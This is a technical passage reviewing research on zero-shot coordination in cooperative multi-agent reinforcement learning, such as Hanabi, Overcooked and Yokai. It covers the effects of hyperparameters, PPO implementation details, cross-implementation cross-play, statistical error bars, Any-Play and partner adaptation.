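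The conjecture also assumes that the step sizes have an infinite sum, so that training can cover any distance, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise eventually vanishes. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet both conditions. A constant learning rate doesn't meet the second condition, and a rate that falls to zero after a fixed number of steps doesn't meet the first.

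The conjecture concerns policies stored as tables and gradient estimates that are correct on average, so even a proof would not fully cover IPPO, which uses neural networks and a critic whose errors bias the estimates. Forkel and colleagues note that outside the idealised setting, the threshold may depend on other hyperparameters. A change in learning rate could conceivably move it, so that an α high enough for one program would be too low for another.

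### What "batch size" means in PPO

In PPO, "batch size" can refer to the minibatch or to all the play the program collects before it learns. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) call the second the iteration batch in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*.

Changing the learning rate can largely compensate for a change in minibatch size. In plain gradient descent, two steps on minibatches of size B have about the same effect as one step on a minibatch of size 2B at twice the learning rate, because the weights barely move between the two smaller steps. Most programs in this field use Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. For Adam, the learning rate should change with the square root of the batch size, so a minibatch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

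*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains why the linear scaling rule fails at large learning rates or small batch sizes. According to *Batch size invariant Adam* (2024), the square-root scaling rule requires strong assumptions, including that noise dominates the gradient estimates.

A larger iteration batch also slows learning per game played. PPO's clipping limits how far the new policy can move from the one that collected the batch, and with a larger batch that older policy stays in place for more games. Adjusting the learning rate doesn't fix this, so Hilton and colleagues measured the distance from a running average of recent policies instead. They tested this on 16 video games with a close relative of PPO, cutting the number of parallel games from 256 to 1 and adjusting the other settings by formula. The average final scores, on a normalised scale,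 differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches.

That result is good for an engineer with a small computer, but you can't tell from final scores whether the strategy has changed. The engineer could choose a learning rate that is correct judged by final score and still end up with agents that fail when paired with agents trained at the original batch size.

### Why published settings can't answer the question

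Papers often list the number of parallel games and minibatches rather than the minibatch size, so readers have to calculate it. For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues ran 1,024 parallel games for 128 steps each and split the data into four minibatches of 1,024 × 128 / 4 = 32,768 steps. For Overcooked, they ran 64 games for 256 steps each and used 16 minibatches of 64 × 256 / 16 = 1,024 steps. In all three games, they made four passes over each batch.

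| Setting | Hanabi | Overcooked | Yokai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Steps collected per batch | 131,072 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Steps per minibatch | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| Gradient steps in the whole run | about 1,220,000 | about 390,000 | about 122,000 |

The Overcooked minibatches are 32 times smaller than those for Hanabi, while the learning rate is only a fifth lower. Training in Overcooked was therefore about 26 times as noisy by the linear rule, and about 4.5 times as noisy by the square-root rule for Adam. High entropy closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in both games, but this doesn't show that batch size makes no difference.

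But the two sets of runs also differed in game, network, λ_GAE, discount factor, reward scale and length of training, any of which could have hidden an effect of batch size or learning rate. The Hanabi and Yokai runs used the same minibatch size and similar learning rates, yet high entropy worked well in one game and ruined play in the other. To isolate the effect of batch size or learning rate, a researcher would have to change only that setting within one game.

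The table lists only the starting learning rates, which Forkel and colleagues lowered steadily during each run. By the noise formula, the updates are noisiest at the start, when a team is likely to begin settling on its conventions.

### Tuning an agent to a new partner

One set of Hanabi experiments varied both learning rate and batch size, but it tested how fast an agent adapts after it meets a new partner. In *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) paired each trained agent with a partner whose policy stayed fixed and let the agent continue learning.

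They measured adaptation regret, which adds up how far the agent falls short of a target score over its games with the new partner. The target was 25, a perfect score. For example, an agent that scored 5, 10 and 15 in three games would have a total regret of 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, or 15 per game. Lower regret means that the agent started with a better score, adapted faster, or both.

For the tuning experiments, Nekoei and colleagues paired an agent trained by off-belief learning with one trained by independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns to predict the return of its own actions. They tried each as the learner. Both learned from a replay buffer, which stores past games, and "batch size" here means the size of the sample drawn from it for each update.

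- **Learning rate.** The original value was 0.0000625, and about 0.0001 worked best. Very low values made adaptation slow, and Nekoei and colleagues suggest that very high ones may overshoot.
- **Batch size.** Smaller batches consistently helped the Q-learning agent adapt. For the off-belief agent, a moderate size of about 256 was best.
- **Parallel play.** The original program ran 80 threads with 80 games each, or 6,400 games at once. Lowering these two numbers helped until they reached about 20, but values of 5 or 10 made adaptation worse.
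- **Replay buffer.** The original buffer held 100,000 games. About 50,000 gave the Q-learning agent the lowest regret, while the off-belief agent did best with the smallest buffer tested.

The result for parallel play arises because the program makes more updates per game when fewer games run at once, and regret is measured over games rather than updates. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that running very few games at once hurts performance because the buffer holds less varied experience. Even with careful tuning, no method adapted well to a group of partners without playing thousands of games.

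These experiments don't show how learning rate or batch size affects an agent's first game with a stranger, because its score in that game depends on its original training, not on the settings for further learning. The task also differs from self-play. The partner's conventions are fixed, so the learner can drop an old convention on its own, whereas in self-play both players would have to switch together.

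### Partners that learn at different speeds

How fast partners learn relative to each other may matter more than the learning speed they share. The evidence comes from the field of emergent communication, which studies languages that agents invent. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which a speaker sees an object with four attributes and sends a message of up to ten symbols. A listener then has to reconstruct the object from the message.

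Rita and colleagues trained two speakers and two listeners together in random pairs. After each round, each agent updated its network with a probability from 0.01 to 1, so agents with a lower probability learned more slowly. They varied this probability rather than the learning rate because high learning rates can cause large, destructive updates.

When the speakers learned much faster than the listeners, the two speakers ended up using nearly the same message for each object. Across the settings tested, the rank correlation between the ratio of speaker to listener learning speed and the similarity of the speakers' languages was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match in order. When the learning speeds of all four agents changed together, the correlation was only 0.13 and not statistically significant.

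Rita and colleagues explain this by looking at the extremes. If listeners learn very slowly, both speakers face almost the same fixed problem, which few messages solve well. If listeners learn very fast, they adjust to whatever a speaker sends, so almost any code works and the speakers have little reason to agree on one.

Learning speed also depends on settings other than the learning rate, such as network size. When trained with a fixed, already trained listener, speakers with 512 units per layer needed about 100 batches to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 250 for 128 units and 900 for 32. Two firms that agree on a learning rate could therefore still train agents that learn at very different speeds. The ratio of the players' learning speeds within each team would matter mainly if they had separate networks, because players that share a network also share its updates.

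These results concern agreement within one group that trained together. Rita and colleagues used six seeds and compared the properties of the resulting languages, but they did not pair a speaker from one run with a listener from another. Speakers could agree perfectly within each run and still use completely different words from one run to the next.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test in two-player Hanabi could start from Forkel and colleagues' settings and combine three learning rates (0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001) with three minibatch sizes (8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 steps). Each iteration would still collect 131,072 steps, split into 16, 4 or 1 minibatches. Eight seeds for each of the nine combinations would make 72 runs. The researchers would make the trained policies greedy, check that every setting gives good self-play scores, and then pair every run with every other.

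If learning rate and batch size determine which convention agents learn, agents trained from different seeds with the same settings would cooperate well with each other but fail with agents trained with different settings. If the settings instead affect how readily a training run breaks symmetries, cross-play between seeds would be poor under certain settings, even when both agents were trained with them.

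The grid can also test the hypothesis that noise selects the convention. By the square-root rule, quadrupling the minibatch size and doubling the learning rate leaves the noise about the same. If the hypothesis is right, agents should be compatible across three combinations: a learning rate of 0.00025 with a minibatch size of 8,192, 0.0005 with 32,768, and 0.001 with 131,072. Agents from the noisiest and least noisy corners of the grid, where the noise differs by a factor of about 16, should coordinate worst with each other.

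The whole grid should run at two values of α, 0.05 and 0.01. At 0.05, seeds already agree under the standard settings, so any failure between settings would be easy to see, though the theorem gives some reason to expect none. At 0.01, seeds often disagree, and the runs would test whether a different learning rate or batch size reduces or increases that disagreement. Eight seeds might be too few at 0.01, since in one of Forkel and colleagues' comparisons, with four seeds at each value, the standard error of the cross-play score was 1.89 points at 0.01 and 0.02 points at 0.05.

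Training would take up almost all the computing time. At more than 40 hours per run on one graphics processor, the 72 runs would take at least 2,880 hours for each value of α. Forkel and colleagues' program can play 5,000 Hanabi games in about a quarter of a second, so testing all 2,556 pairs in both seatings would take less than half an hour.

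## Does a different implementation of the same method break coordination?

Two firms that use the same method, entropy coefficient and learning rate will still write different programs. Only one systematic study has tested whether these differences harm coordination. Wolski and colleagues compared eleven variants of one program in Yokai and found that agents did about as well with partners from another variant as with partners from their own. Earlier research on single agents had given good reason to expect a worse result.

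### What the description of PPO leaves open

IPPO applies the PPO algorithm to each agent separately. PPO's original code, released in a collection called Baselines, contains many choices that the PPO paper doesn't explain. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists them. Thirteen apply to any task, and the rest are for Atari video games, robot control, LSTM networks and compound actions.

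Some implementation differences look trivial. Adam, the optimiser, adds a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Baselines sets it to 0.00001, while the default is 0.0000001 in one popular library and 0.00000001 in another. The PPO paper doesn't mention the constant, so an engineer who works from the paper will probably use her library's default.

Other implementation details, such as the size of the starting weights, could plausibly affect conventions. Baselines scales the initial weights of the policy's last layer by 0.01, so a new agent chooses almost evenly among its actions. If the network's raw outputs for two equally good hints differ by 0.01, the agent picks one about 1 per cent more often than the other. With a scale of 1, the same outputs would differ by 1, and the agent would pick one hint 2.7 times as often. The agent would then have a much stronger preference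 before earning any reward, and self-play could amplify it.

Another is the normalisation of advantages. In each minibatch, Baselines subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation, which changes the effective strength of α. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2. Dividing by it makes every advantage five times as large, while the entropy bonus stays the same. An α of 0.05 then works like 0.01 in a program that skips this step, and in two-player Hanabi those two values separated near-perfect agreement between seeds from frequent failure. (Normalisation also cancels the scale of the rewards, so the rule that doubling every reward is like halving α holds only for programs without it.)

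Value clipping limits how far the critic's forecast can move per batch. If the forecast was 10, the target from observed returns is 12, and the limit is 0.2, training stops raising the forecast at 10.2 until the next batch. This could delay the correction of a critic that by chance overrates one of two equal hints, but it could also keep such an error from growing quickly, so it's hard to predict whether clipping would make runs agree more or less.

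These implementation choices have large effects on scores. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, the first Baselines version of PPO scored 275 points in the Atari game Breakout, a 2018 version scored 114 and the January 2020 version scored 409. The figures come from different sources and test conditions, but all three versions of PPO come from the same organisation.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that code-level choices account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, the algorithm it was meant to improve on, and concluded that these choices fundamentally change how the methods work. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) lists the five main additions in Baselines: value clipping, an annealed learning rate, orthogonal starting weights, reward normalisation and observation normalisation.

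### Five programs for one algorithm

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO from five widely used libraries with the same hyperparameters, training five agents with each library on 56 Atari games. With three of the libraries, half of the agents beat a professional human player's score, compared with fewer than 15 per cent with the other two.

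Tianshou was one of the weak libraries, and its agents scored poorly in Breakout. Yet according to the ICLR Blog Track post, its developers had reported about 400 points in that game, a score as good as those of the strong libraries. Perhaps the versions differed, or the developers prepared the game in a way that the shared hyperparameters don't cover.

Even the three strong programs differed significantly in nine games. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, and the other two 0.88 and 0.95 million. Hundal and colleagues traced this gap to the maximum length of a game. The other two programs used a game library that stopped play after 108,000 frames, while the one Baselines used allowed longer games. With the same limit, Baselines averaged 0.85 million. Matching the limits removed the differences in three of the nine games. The programs also clipped gradients differently, but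 switching clipping off had no effect, and the differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

The cause in Atlantis was a default in the game software, outside the PPO code, so even a line-by-line comparison of two PPO implementations would not reveal it.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated three experiments from an earlier hyperparameter study, using a different implementation of the same algorithm. Two of the three conclusions changed. The larger network no longer beat the medium one, and unscaled rewards no longer beat scaled ones.

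All of these agents played alone, so the results measure how well they learn, not whether they could work together. Agents from two programs may have compatible or conflicting conventions, whether or not they are equally skilled.

### The cross-implementation test

Wolski and colleagues looked at coordination directly. They trained IPPO agents with Other-Play in Yokai.

They began with three kinds of network (GRU, LSTM and feedforward) and two values of α, 0.01 and 0.05. Then they built further implementations by changing details of the program:

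- λ_GAE and the discount factor γ
- the learning-rate schedule, either constant or falling during training
- gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size
- value clipping
- the method for drawing the starting weights, either orthogonal or Xavier
- the number of hidden layers
- the number of minibatches

This gave 22 implementations. They trained each with eight seeds, producing 176 joint policies. To exclude incompetent agents, they discarded every implementation with an average self-play score below 5. The eleven that remained all used GRU or LSTM networks.

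To compare them, let XP(k, m) be the average cross-play score over all pairs with one run from implementation k and one from implementation m. With eight seeds each, there are 64 such pairs. When k and m are the same implementation, XP(k, k) is its ordinary inter-seed cross-play score, which leaves out pairings of a run with itself. For K implementations, the two summary scores are

WIXP = (1/K) · Σ XP(k, k), summed over all k,

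XIXP = (1/(K(K − 1))) · Σ XP(k, m), summed over all k and m with k ≠ m.

Within-implementation cross-play (WIXP) is the baseline and reflects any coordination failures between seeds of the same program. Cross-implementation cross-play (XIXP) also reflects failures caused by differences between programs. The gap WIXP − XIXP is therefore the additional loss in performance from pairing agents trained with different code.

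Cross-play within one implementation (WIXP) scored 4.889 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.611 to 5.168), and cross-play between implementations (XIXP) scored 4.849 (4.755 to 4.943). The gap of 0.04 points is less than 1 per cent of the score. Wolski and colleagues conclude that, at least for Other-Play, ordinary inter-seed cross-play is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding cross-implementation test.

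Both scores are below 5, although every surviving implementation averaged 5 or more in self-play. So agents scored lower with new partners, but most or all of that drop already appeared between seeds of the same program.

### How α can matter without creating a gap

The result does not necessarily conflict with the entropy experiments, in which one setting changed Hanabi cross-play by 9 points, because the gap measures something narrower than the effect of a setting.

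Take the two robots that must both swerve left or both swerve right, and earn 1 if they match. Suppose a fraction p of the runs from one program learn "left", and a fraction q of the runs from another. Two runs of the first program match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two runs of the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². A mixed pair matches with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaging the first two and subtracting the third gives

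WIXP − XIXP = (p − q)².

| Runs that learn "left", program 1 | Runs that learn "left", program 2 | WIXP | XIXP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, partners crash half the time and there is no gap, because both programs choose either convention with equal probability. A gap appears only if the code biases the programs towards different conventions, and a mild bias produces a very small gap. The bottom row is the dangerous case, because each firm sees perfect agreement among its own seeds but its agents fail completely with the other firm's.

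If two implementations use the same α, changing it can move both from the top row to the third without creating a gap between their scores within and across implementations. In two-player Hanabi, both scores might well be about 15 when α is 0.01 and about 24 when it is 0.05.

The gap between WIXP and XIXP can be zero even when a harmful detail differs between the programs. Suppose runs of program A score 24 with one another, runs of program B score 14, and mixed pairs score 19. WIXP and XIXP are then both 19, even though program B scores 10 points lower than program A when each is paired with its own seeds. The two averages therefore don't fully support the conclusion of Wolski and colleagues that their implementation details do not meaningfully affect cross-play. Comparing the eleven separate XP(k, k) scores would test that claim better.

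The main test may not have varied α at all. In self-play, 0.05 beat 0.01 for all three kinds of network, so the filter may have removed more of the agents with 0.01, and the paper's text doesn't report whether any remained. If some did, the small gap would be more impressive, since Hanabi agents trained by plain IPPO with different values cooperated well only when both values were high and fairly close together. In that case, Other-Play might explain the difference, because it discourages agents from breaking symmetries whatever the value of α.

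### Which differences the test left out

Half of the implementations failed the filter. This is evidence that coding choices matter a lot for learning Yokai, but it doesn't show whether they matter for coordinating with strangers. The filter is fairly realistic, since a firm whose agents couldn't play would presumably fix its code before they met anybody else's. But it restricts the finding to programs that already perform acceptably. We can't tell from this study whether the details that ruined self-play would also have changed the conventions if the agents had trained long enough to learn the game.

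Nor does a self-play filter guarantee that the remaining programs are good ones for cross-play, as the λ_GAE experiments in Hanabi showed.

The implementations also varied only modestly. Wolski and colleagues single out one, a GRU agent without value clipping, whose name suggests that each variant changed one detail of a base program. If so, any two variants with the same network and α differ in at most two details, whereas programs from separate teams might differ in twenty. The list of details included three of the five main additions in Baselines, but not the other two, the normalisation of rewards and of observations. It also left out the normalisation of advantages and the starting learning rate. The schedule and the number of minibatches affect how noisy training is, so the study offers some indirect evidence about noise.

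Everything else came from a single code base, including the program that runs Yokai, the way agents see the cards, the list of symmetries and the code that applies them. Someone working from the Other-Play paper would have to make their own decisions about these things, but the variants could not differ in them or in any bugs in the shared code. In OvercookedV2, one such decision, how agents see the kitchen, may have mattered more than Other-Play did. Jakob Foerster, who helped invent Other-Play, is also a co-author of the test, which may matter because an outside team would have only the published description to work from.

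Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one game, one underlying learner and one coordination method, and they leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning or off-belief learning. The early Hanabi test by Hu and colleagues is a reason for caution about other games too, because Other-Play alone left a large gap between agents with different networks.

### Why cross-play scores need special error bars

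A table of cross-play scores contains far less independent information than its size suggests. Eight runs give 8 × 7 = 56 off-diagonal scores, one for each way to put two different runs in seats 1 and 2. Each run appears in 14 of them, so one bad run lowers a quarter of the scores.

Suppose seven of the runs score 24 with one another, and the eighth, a bad run, scores 4 with each of them. The average of the 56 scores is 19. The usual formula for the standard error divides their standard deviation by √56, which gives 1.2 points. Suppose also that one run in eight from this program is bad on average, and that somebody repeats the experiment with eight new runs. About a third of the time there will be no bad run, and the average will be 24. With two bad runs, it will be 14.7. Over many repeats, the average would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, more than three times what the usual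 formula gives.

Forkel and colleagues point out that most earlier papers on zero-shot coordination calculated their error bars in this way. They propose using each run only once. Eight runs make four separate pairs, such as 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. If XPⱼ is the score of pair j, averaged over both seatings, and m is the number of pairs, the estimates are

μ̂ = (1/m) · Σ XPⱼ,

σ̂² = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ (XPⱼ − μ̂)²,

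and the standard error of μ̂ is σ̂/√m. In the example, three pairs score 24 and one scores 4. The average is again 19, but the standard error is now 5.0, which is much closer to the truth.

The average over all 56 scores is unbiased, as Forkel and colleagues also note, but its error bar is wrong. A researcher can keep the full average and estimate its error by resampling whole runs instead of individual scores.

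Wolski and colleagues used the separate-pairs method, which gives the same expected average as playing every seed with every other but makes the result depend more on the draw. One of their arguments for the method is that it protects the average. In their GRU implementation without value clipping, three of the eight seeds were clearly weaker than the rest, and they suggest that these seeds would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings if every seed played every other. In that case, 18 of the 28 pairs, or 64 per cent, would include a weak seed. With four separate pairs, either two or three include one, so the share is 50 or 75 per cent depending on the draw, and 64 per cent on average.

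### Scores that cluster

Even a correct formula can fail when there are few runs, because cross-play scores often fall into clusters. Wolski and colleagues saw this in Yokai, so they trained eight seeds per implementation.

In a game where half of all runs learn one convention and half learn another, matched pairs might score 24 and mismatched pairs 6, for a true average of 15. Four separate pairs will all give the same score one time in eight. When this happens, the estimated standard error is zero, but the estimated average is off by 9 points.

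Rare clusters are easy to miss. If one run in ten learns something odd, a batch of four runs will include none of these 66 per cent of the time, and a batch of eight will include none 43 per cent of the time.

### How precise are the two averages?

The intervals for WIXP and XIXP overlap, but that does not prove the two are equal. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.05. If the two averages were independent, the 95 per cent interval for their difference of 0.04 would run from about −0.25 to 0.33.

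The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small gain to a 7 per cent loss from pairing different implementations. Someone who regarded a 10 per cent loss as unimportant could reasonably call the two scores equivalent, but checking whether the loss exceeds 5 per cent would require more runs.

This interval is rough. The eleven implementations give 44 separate pairs within implementations (four each) and 440 pairs between them (eight for each of 55 combinations). The widths of the published intervals are consistent with treating these 44 and 440 pairs as independent. But the pairs come from only 88 joint policies, so each policy appears in ten of the 440 pairs, and the interval for XIXP is probably too narrow. However, the same policies contribute to both averages, so a weak run lowers both WIXP and XIXP, and the difference between them varies less than the calculation above assumes.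 Resampling whole runs within each implementation and recalculating the gap each time would address both problems.

### The same settings, two results

Forkel and colleagues published two conflicting cross-play results for two-player Hanabi at an α of 0.01. One table gives 15.45, with a standard error of 1.89, and the other gives 22.78, with a reported error of 0.79. The difference shows how misleading the results from a batch of four runs can be.

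The stated settings match, including the hyperparameters, which the paper gives in a single list for all its Hanabi experiments. The researchers also calculated both averages in the same way.

Taken at face value, the error bars make chance an unlikely explanation. The difference of 7.3 points is about 3.6 times its combined standard error. But both error bars come from the usual formula, which Forkel and colleagues kept for these tables to match earlier papers and save computing time. The game with two conventions shows what can happen when four runs all play one another:

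| Split of the four runs | Probability | Average cross-play | Standard error by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four learn the same convention | 1/8 | 24 | 0 |
| Three learn one, one learns the other | 1/2 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Two learn each | 3/8 | 12 | 2.6 |

Two researchers using the same program could report 24 with no error and 15 ± 2.7. Hanabi has many more conventions than this example, and some of them clash only slightly, but this kind of luck could produce the two published numbers.

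The self-play scores suggest that something else may also have differed. They were 24.51 ± 0.02 in one table and 24.18 ± 0.10 in the other, a difference of more than three times its combined standard error. The problem of shared runs doesn't arise here, because each run counts only once in a self-play average. But with four runs on each side, this is only weak evidence. At an α of 0.05, the two tables agree almost exactly.

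If two teams had each published one of the low-α results, readers would probably have wrongly blamed the difference on their code. A cross-implementation test needs enough seeds per program to separate the effect of the code from variation between seeds, particularly at settings where different seeds of a single program already produce different results.

### What such tests cost

Training takes nearly all of the computing time. Each of Wolski and colleagues' 176 Yokai runs took up to 9 hours on one graphics processor, for a total of up to 1,584 hours. Hanabi runs take much longer. The table applies the same design, 22 implementations with eight seeds each, to the training times Forkel and colleagues report. They used a different graphics processor, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

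| Game and method | Hours per run | Hours for 176 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yokai, IPPO with Other-Play | up to 9 | up to 1,584 |
| Hanabi, IPPO, 2 players | more than 40 | more than 7,040 |
| Hanabi, IPPO, 5 players | more than 100 | more than 17,600 |
| Hanabi, off-belief learning to level 6, 2 players | more than 240 | more than 42,240 |

The last row equals almost five years of computing on a single processor, which helps explain why nobody has run the test on off-belief learning. For comparison, Hundal and colleagues used about 10,000 hours for their Atari study.

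Valid error bars also take more training in games with more players, because each independent score needs one run per seat. Four independent scores take 8 runs in two-player Hanabi and 20 in five-player Hanabi. At the training times above, a single implementation needs more than 320 hours for the two-player game and more than 2,000 for the five-player game.

Some of this computing time was avoidable, since half of the Yokai runs belonged to implementations that the filter then removed. Training two seeds of each implementation first, applying the filter, and training the other six seeds only for the eleven that passed would have taken up to 990 hours. However, two seeds may be too few to classify a borderline implementation correctly.

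A test with independently written programs might require less training than one with many variants of the same program, if research groups shared agents they had already trained. The groups would first have to write a translation layer, because their programs may number the cards and actions differently or present the observations in another order. They would also have to avoid introducing new conventions through that layer, for example by randomly matching one program's colours to the other's in every game.

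## What happens when the partner was trained by a different method?

Agents trained by different methods usually play much worse together than agents from different runs of one method. Lucas and Allen (2022) found in *Any-Play* that Hanabi agents trained by off-belief learning average 24.2 points with one another but 5.2 with agents trained in other ways. Researchers disagree about whether a low score with agents trained in other ways counts against a method.

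### Should the parties agree on a method?

Treutlein and colleagues assume that the parties have agreed on the high-level idea behind their training method, and Wolski and colleagues kept that assumption when they varied the code. The assumption makes the problem well defined, because a method only has to produce agents that work with each other. Without agreement, no method could produce agents that work with every possible partner. In the ten-lever game, one partner might always pull lever 3 and another always lever 7, and no player can be sure of matching both the first time they meet.

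Nekoei and colleagues want to test agents with partners trained by other methods, but they concede much of this. They say it is unreasonable, at least in Hanabi, to expect one algorithm to play well with any expert partner. But they conclude that agents should learn to adapt quickly, since partners and tasks also change over time.

Lucas and Allen object to assuming that teammates share an algorithm, because nobody can guarantee this in the real world. They cite an experiment by Siu and colleagues, who paired human Hanabi players with an agent that had state-of-the-art cross-play scores. The players disliked the agent and strongly preferred a teammate not optimised for cross-play.

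If an industry can agree on a standard training method, its agents only need to work with others trained the same way. A firm whose agents must work with whatever is already in use needs the harder test, with partners trained by other methods. In the 2018 and 2019 Hanabi competitions, the winning scores were 20.6 for agents playing with copies of themselves and 13.2 for agents playing with other entries.

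### Any-Play

Lucas and Allen call the harder test inter-algorithm cross-play. For a method A, the score is

inter-XP(A) = average of J(π, π′),

where π is an agent trained by A and π′ an agent trained by any other method in the pool. They also propose a training method, Any-Play, that is meant to raise this score.

Any-Play gives the two players different roles. At the start of each game, the program draws a number z between 1 and N and shows it only to the "specialiser". The other player, the "accommodator", has an extra network output that guesses z from the specialiser's play. Both players receive the reward

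r + w · log q(z),

where r is the ordinary game reward, w is a weight, and q(z) is the probability that the guess assigns to the correct number. With 16 possible numbers, a blind guess adds −2.77w and a confident correct one adds 0. The specialiser therefore learns N recognisably different styles of play that still score well, and the accommodator gets practice with all of them. Only the accommodator plays in the tests.

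Whether separate runs cooperate can depend on N, the number of styles. Lucas and Allen tried one to six styles in the version of the cat/dog game where revealing the pet carries a 5-point penalty, with ten runs for each. Four was the only number with which every pair of runs cooperated. The first player has four actions, and with four styles she uses her action only to show which style she is playing. Her action then gives no information about the pet, so her partner learns to guess only when he can see it. With any other number, some runs developed incompatible codes. Two firms that both used Any-Play would therefore also have to choose N correctly.

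Lucas and Allen tested Any-Play in Hanabi by adding it to SAD, the learner that Hu and colleagues had combined with Other-Play. They trained 24 agents and borrowed 104 from earlier papers, covering nine methods in total. Each pair played 2,500 games. The last column of the table covers only partners trained by three ordinary self-play methods: SAD, independent Q-learning, and value decomposition, which learns the team's return as a sum of one value per agent.

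| Method | Self-play | Same method, other runs | All other methods | Ordinary self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | not tested |
| Value decomposition | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | not tested |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | not tested |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
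| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Any-Play scored highest with partners trained by other methods, but its scores were still low, and it lost 1.6 points in self-play. Its lead over SAD with the auxiliary task alone was only 1.1 points. That lead is less certain than the published standard errors of 0.02 or less suggest, because they reflect the huge number of games played rather than the dozen or so trained agents behind each average.

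Other-Play raised scores by 4.4 points when agents were paired with partners from other runs of the same method, but gave no gain when the partners were trained by other methods. This is unsurprising, since agents trained without Other-Play still have their own colour conventions.

The pool also favours some methods. The best Any-Play method was built on SAD, and so were 86 of the 116 agents it was paired with from outside its own group. Off-belief agents had no partners so closely related to them. Lucas and Allen acknowledge that a pool can be biased this way and that scores from different pools can't be compared. They argue that building on SAD was probably a handicap, since plain SAD did worse than the two simpler learners when paired with other methods.

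Lucas and Allen think the usual test, a method's score across its own runs, is a poor guide to its score with other methods. They report a correlation of only 0.24 between the two scores, but the correlation is weak almost entirely because of off-belief learning. Without it, the published averages for the other eight methods give a correlation of about 0.95, though many of the outside partners were trained by closely related methods.

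Off-belief learning shows why the usual test, pairing agents from separate runs of the same method, can mislead. Agents can cooperate across runs because many kinds of partner understand their play, or because every run produces the same unusual policy. The two cases look identical until the agents play with a partner trained by a different method.

### How quickly can an agent adapt?

Nekoei and colleagues built a pool of agents trained with independent Q-learning, value decomposition, versions of both with Other-Play, and off-belief learning. They used 16 network designs that differed in memory type and in the number and size of layers. Their off-belief agents also did well with each other but poorly with ordinary self-play agents.

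They then measured adaptation regret, the total shortfall from a target score while an agent keeps learning with a fixed partner. For learner i with partner j after T games, it is

R_T(i, j) = T · C*ⱼ − expected value of (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where C*ⱼ is the target score for that partner and Cₜ is the pair's score in game t. Instead of a perfect 25, the target could be the best score anyone can reach with that partner, or the partner's self-play score.

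Regret combines the starting score with the speed of learning, so the winner can depend on when the test stops. Suppose one agent scores 2 in each of its first 100 games and 20 in each game after that, while another always scores 12. After 200 games, the first has a regret of 2,800 and the second 2,600. After 1,000 games, the figures are 6,800 and 13,000. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores themselves.

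The study paired each of its five learners with five partners, one of them an off-belief agent. With ordinary settings, learners needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by a different algorithm or with a different architecture, far more than the ten games Bard and colleagues proposed for watching a new team. With the most varied partners, the off-belief learner and the independent Q-learner started at about the same score. The Q-learner was ahead after 20,000 games, but the off-belief learner overtook it after about 200,000. Both Q-learning methods also adapted better without Other-Play. These comparisons rest on one randomly chosen agent per method, so the order might have been different with another seed.

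An agent can adapt much faster by recognising its partner's strategy than by retraining its own network. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts, 2022) gave an agent a library of existing Hanabi policies. After each of the partner's moves, the agent estimates the cards in its own hand and which policy would probably have made that move. It then plays the policy it has identified most often so far.

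The library held a Rainbow agent, four hand-written programs, and two seeds of multi-agent PPO, a relative of IPPO. When the library included the partner's policy, the average score over the seven partners was 18.1. Without it, the average was 11.6 in the first game, compared with 5.8 for an agent that picked one of the remaining policies at random and kept it. In a series of four games, in which the agent kept a policy once it had worked, the average rose to 14.4. The best available policy for each partner would have averaged 15.6. The method depends on having a suitable policy in the library, and each hand-written program had a close relative there.

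Without adaptation, a different method was also not always a bigger obstacle than a different seed. One PPO agent scored about 16 with Rainbow, roughly the same as with the other PPO seed. The other PPO agent scored about 9 with Rainbow. Both PPO agents scored less than 0.1 with two of the hand-written programs.

### Training with a varied population

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained 32 agents in self-play from different seeds and kept three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the final one, and the one whose reward was closest to half of the final reward. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 frozen policies.

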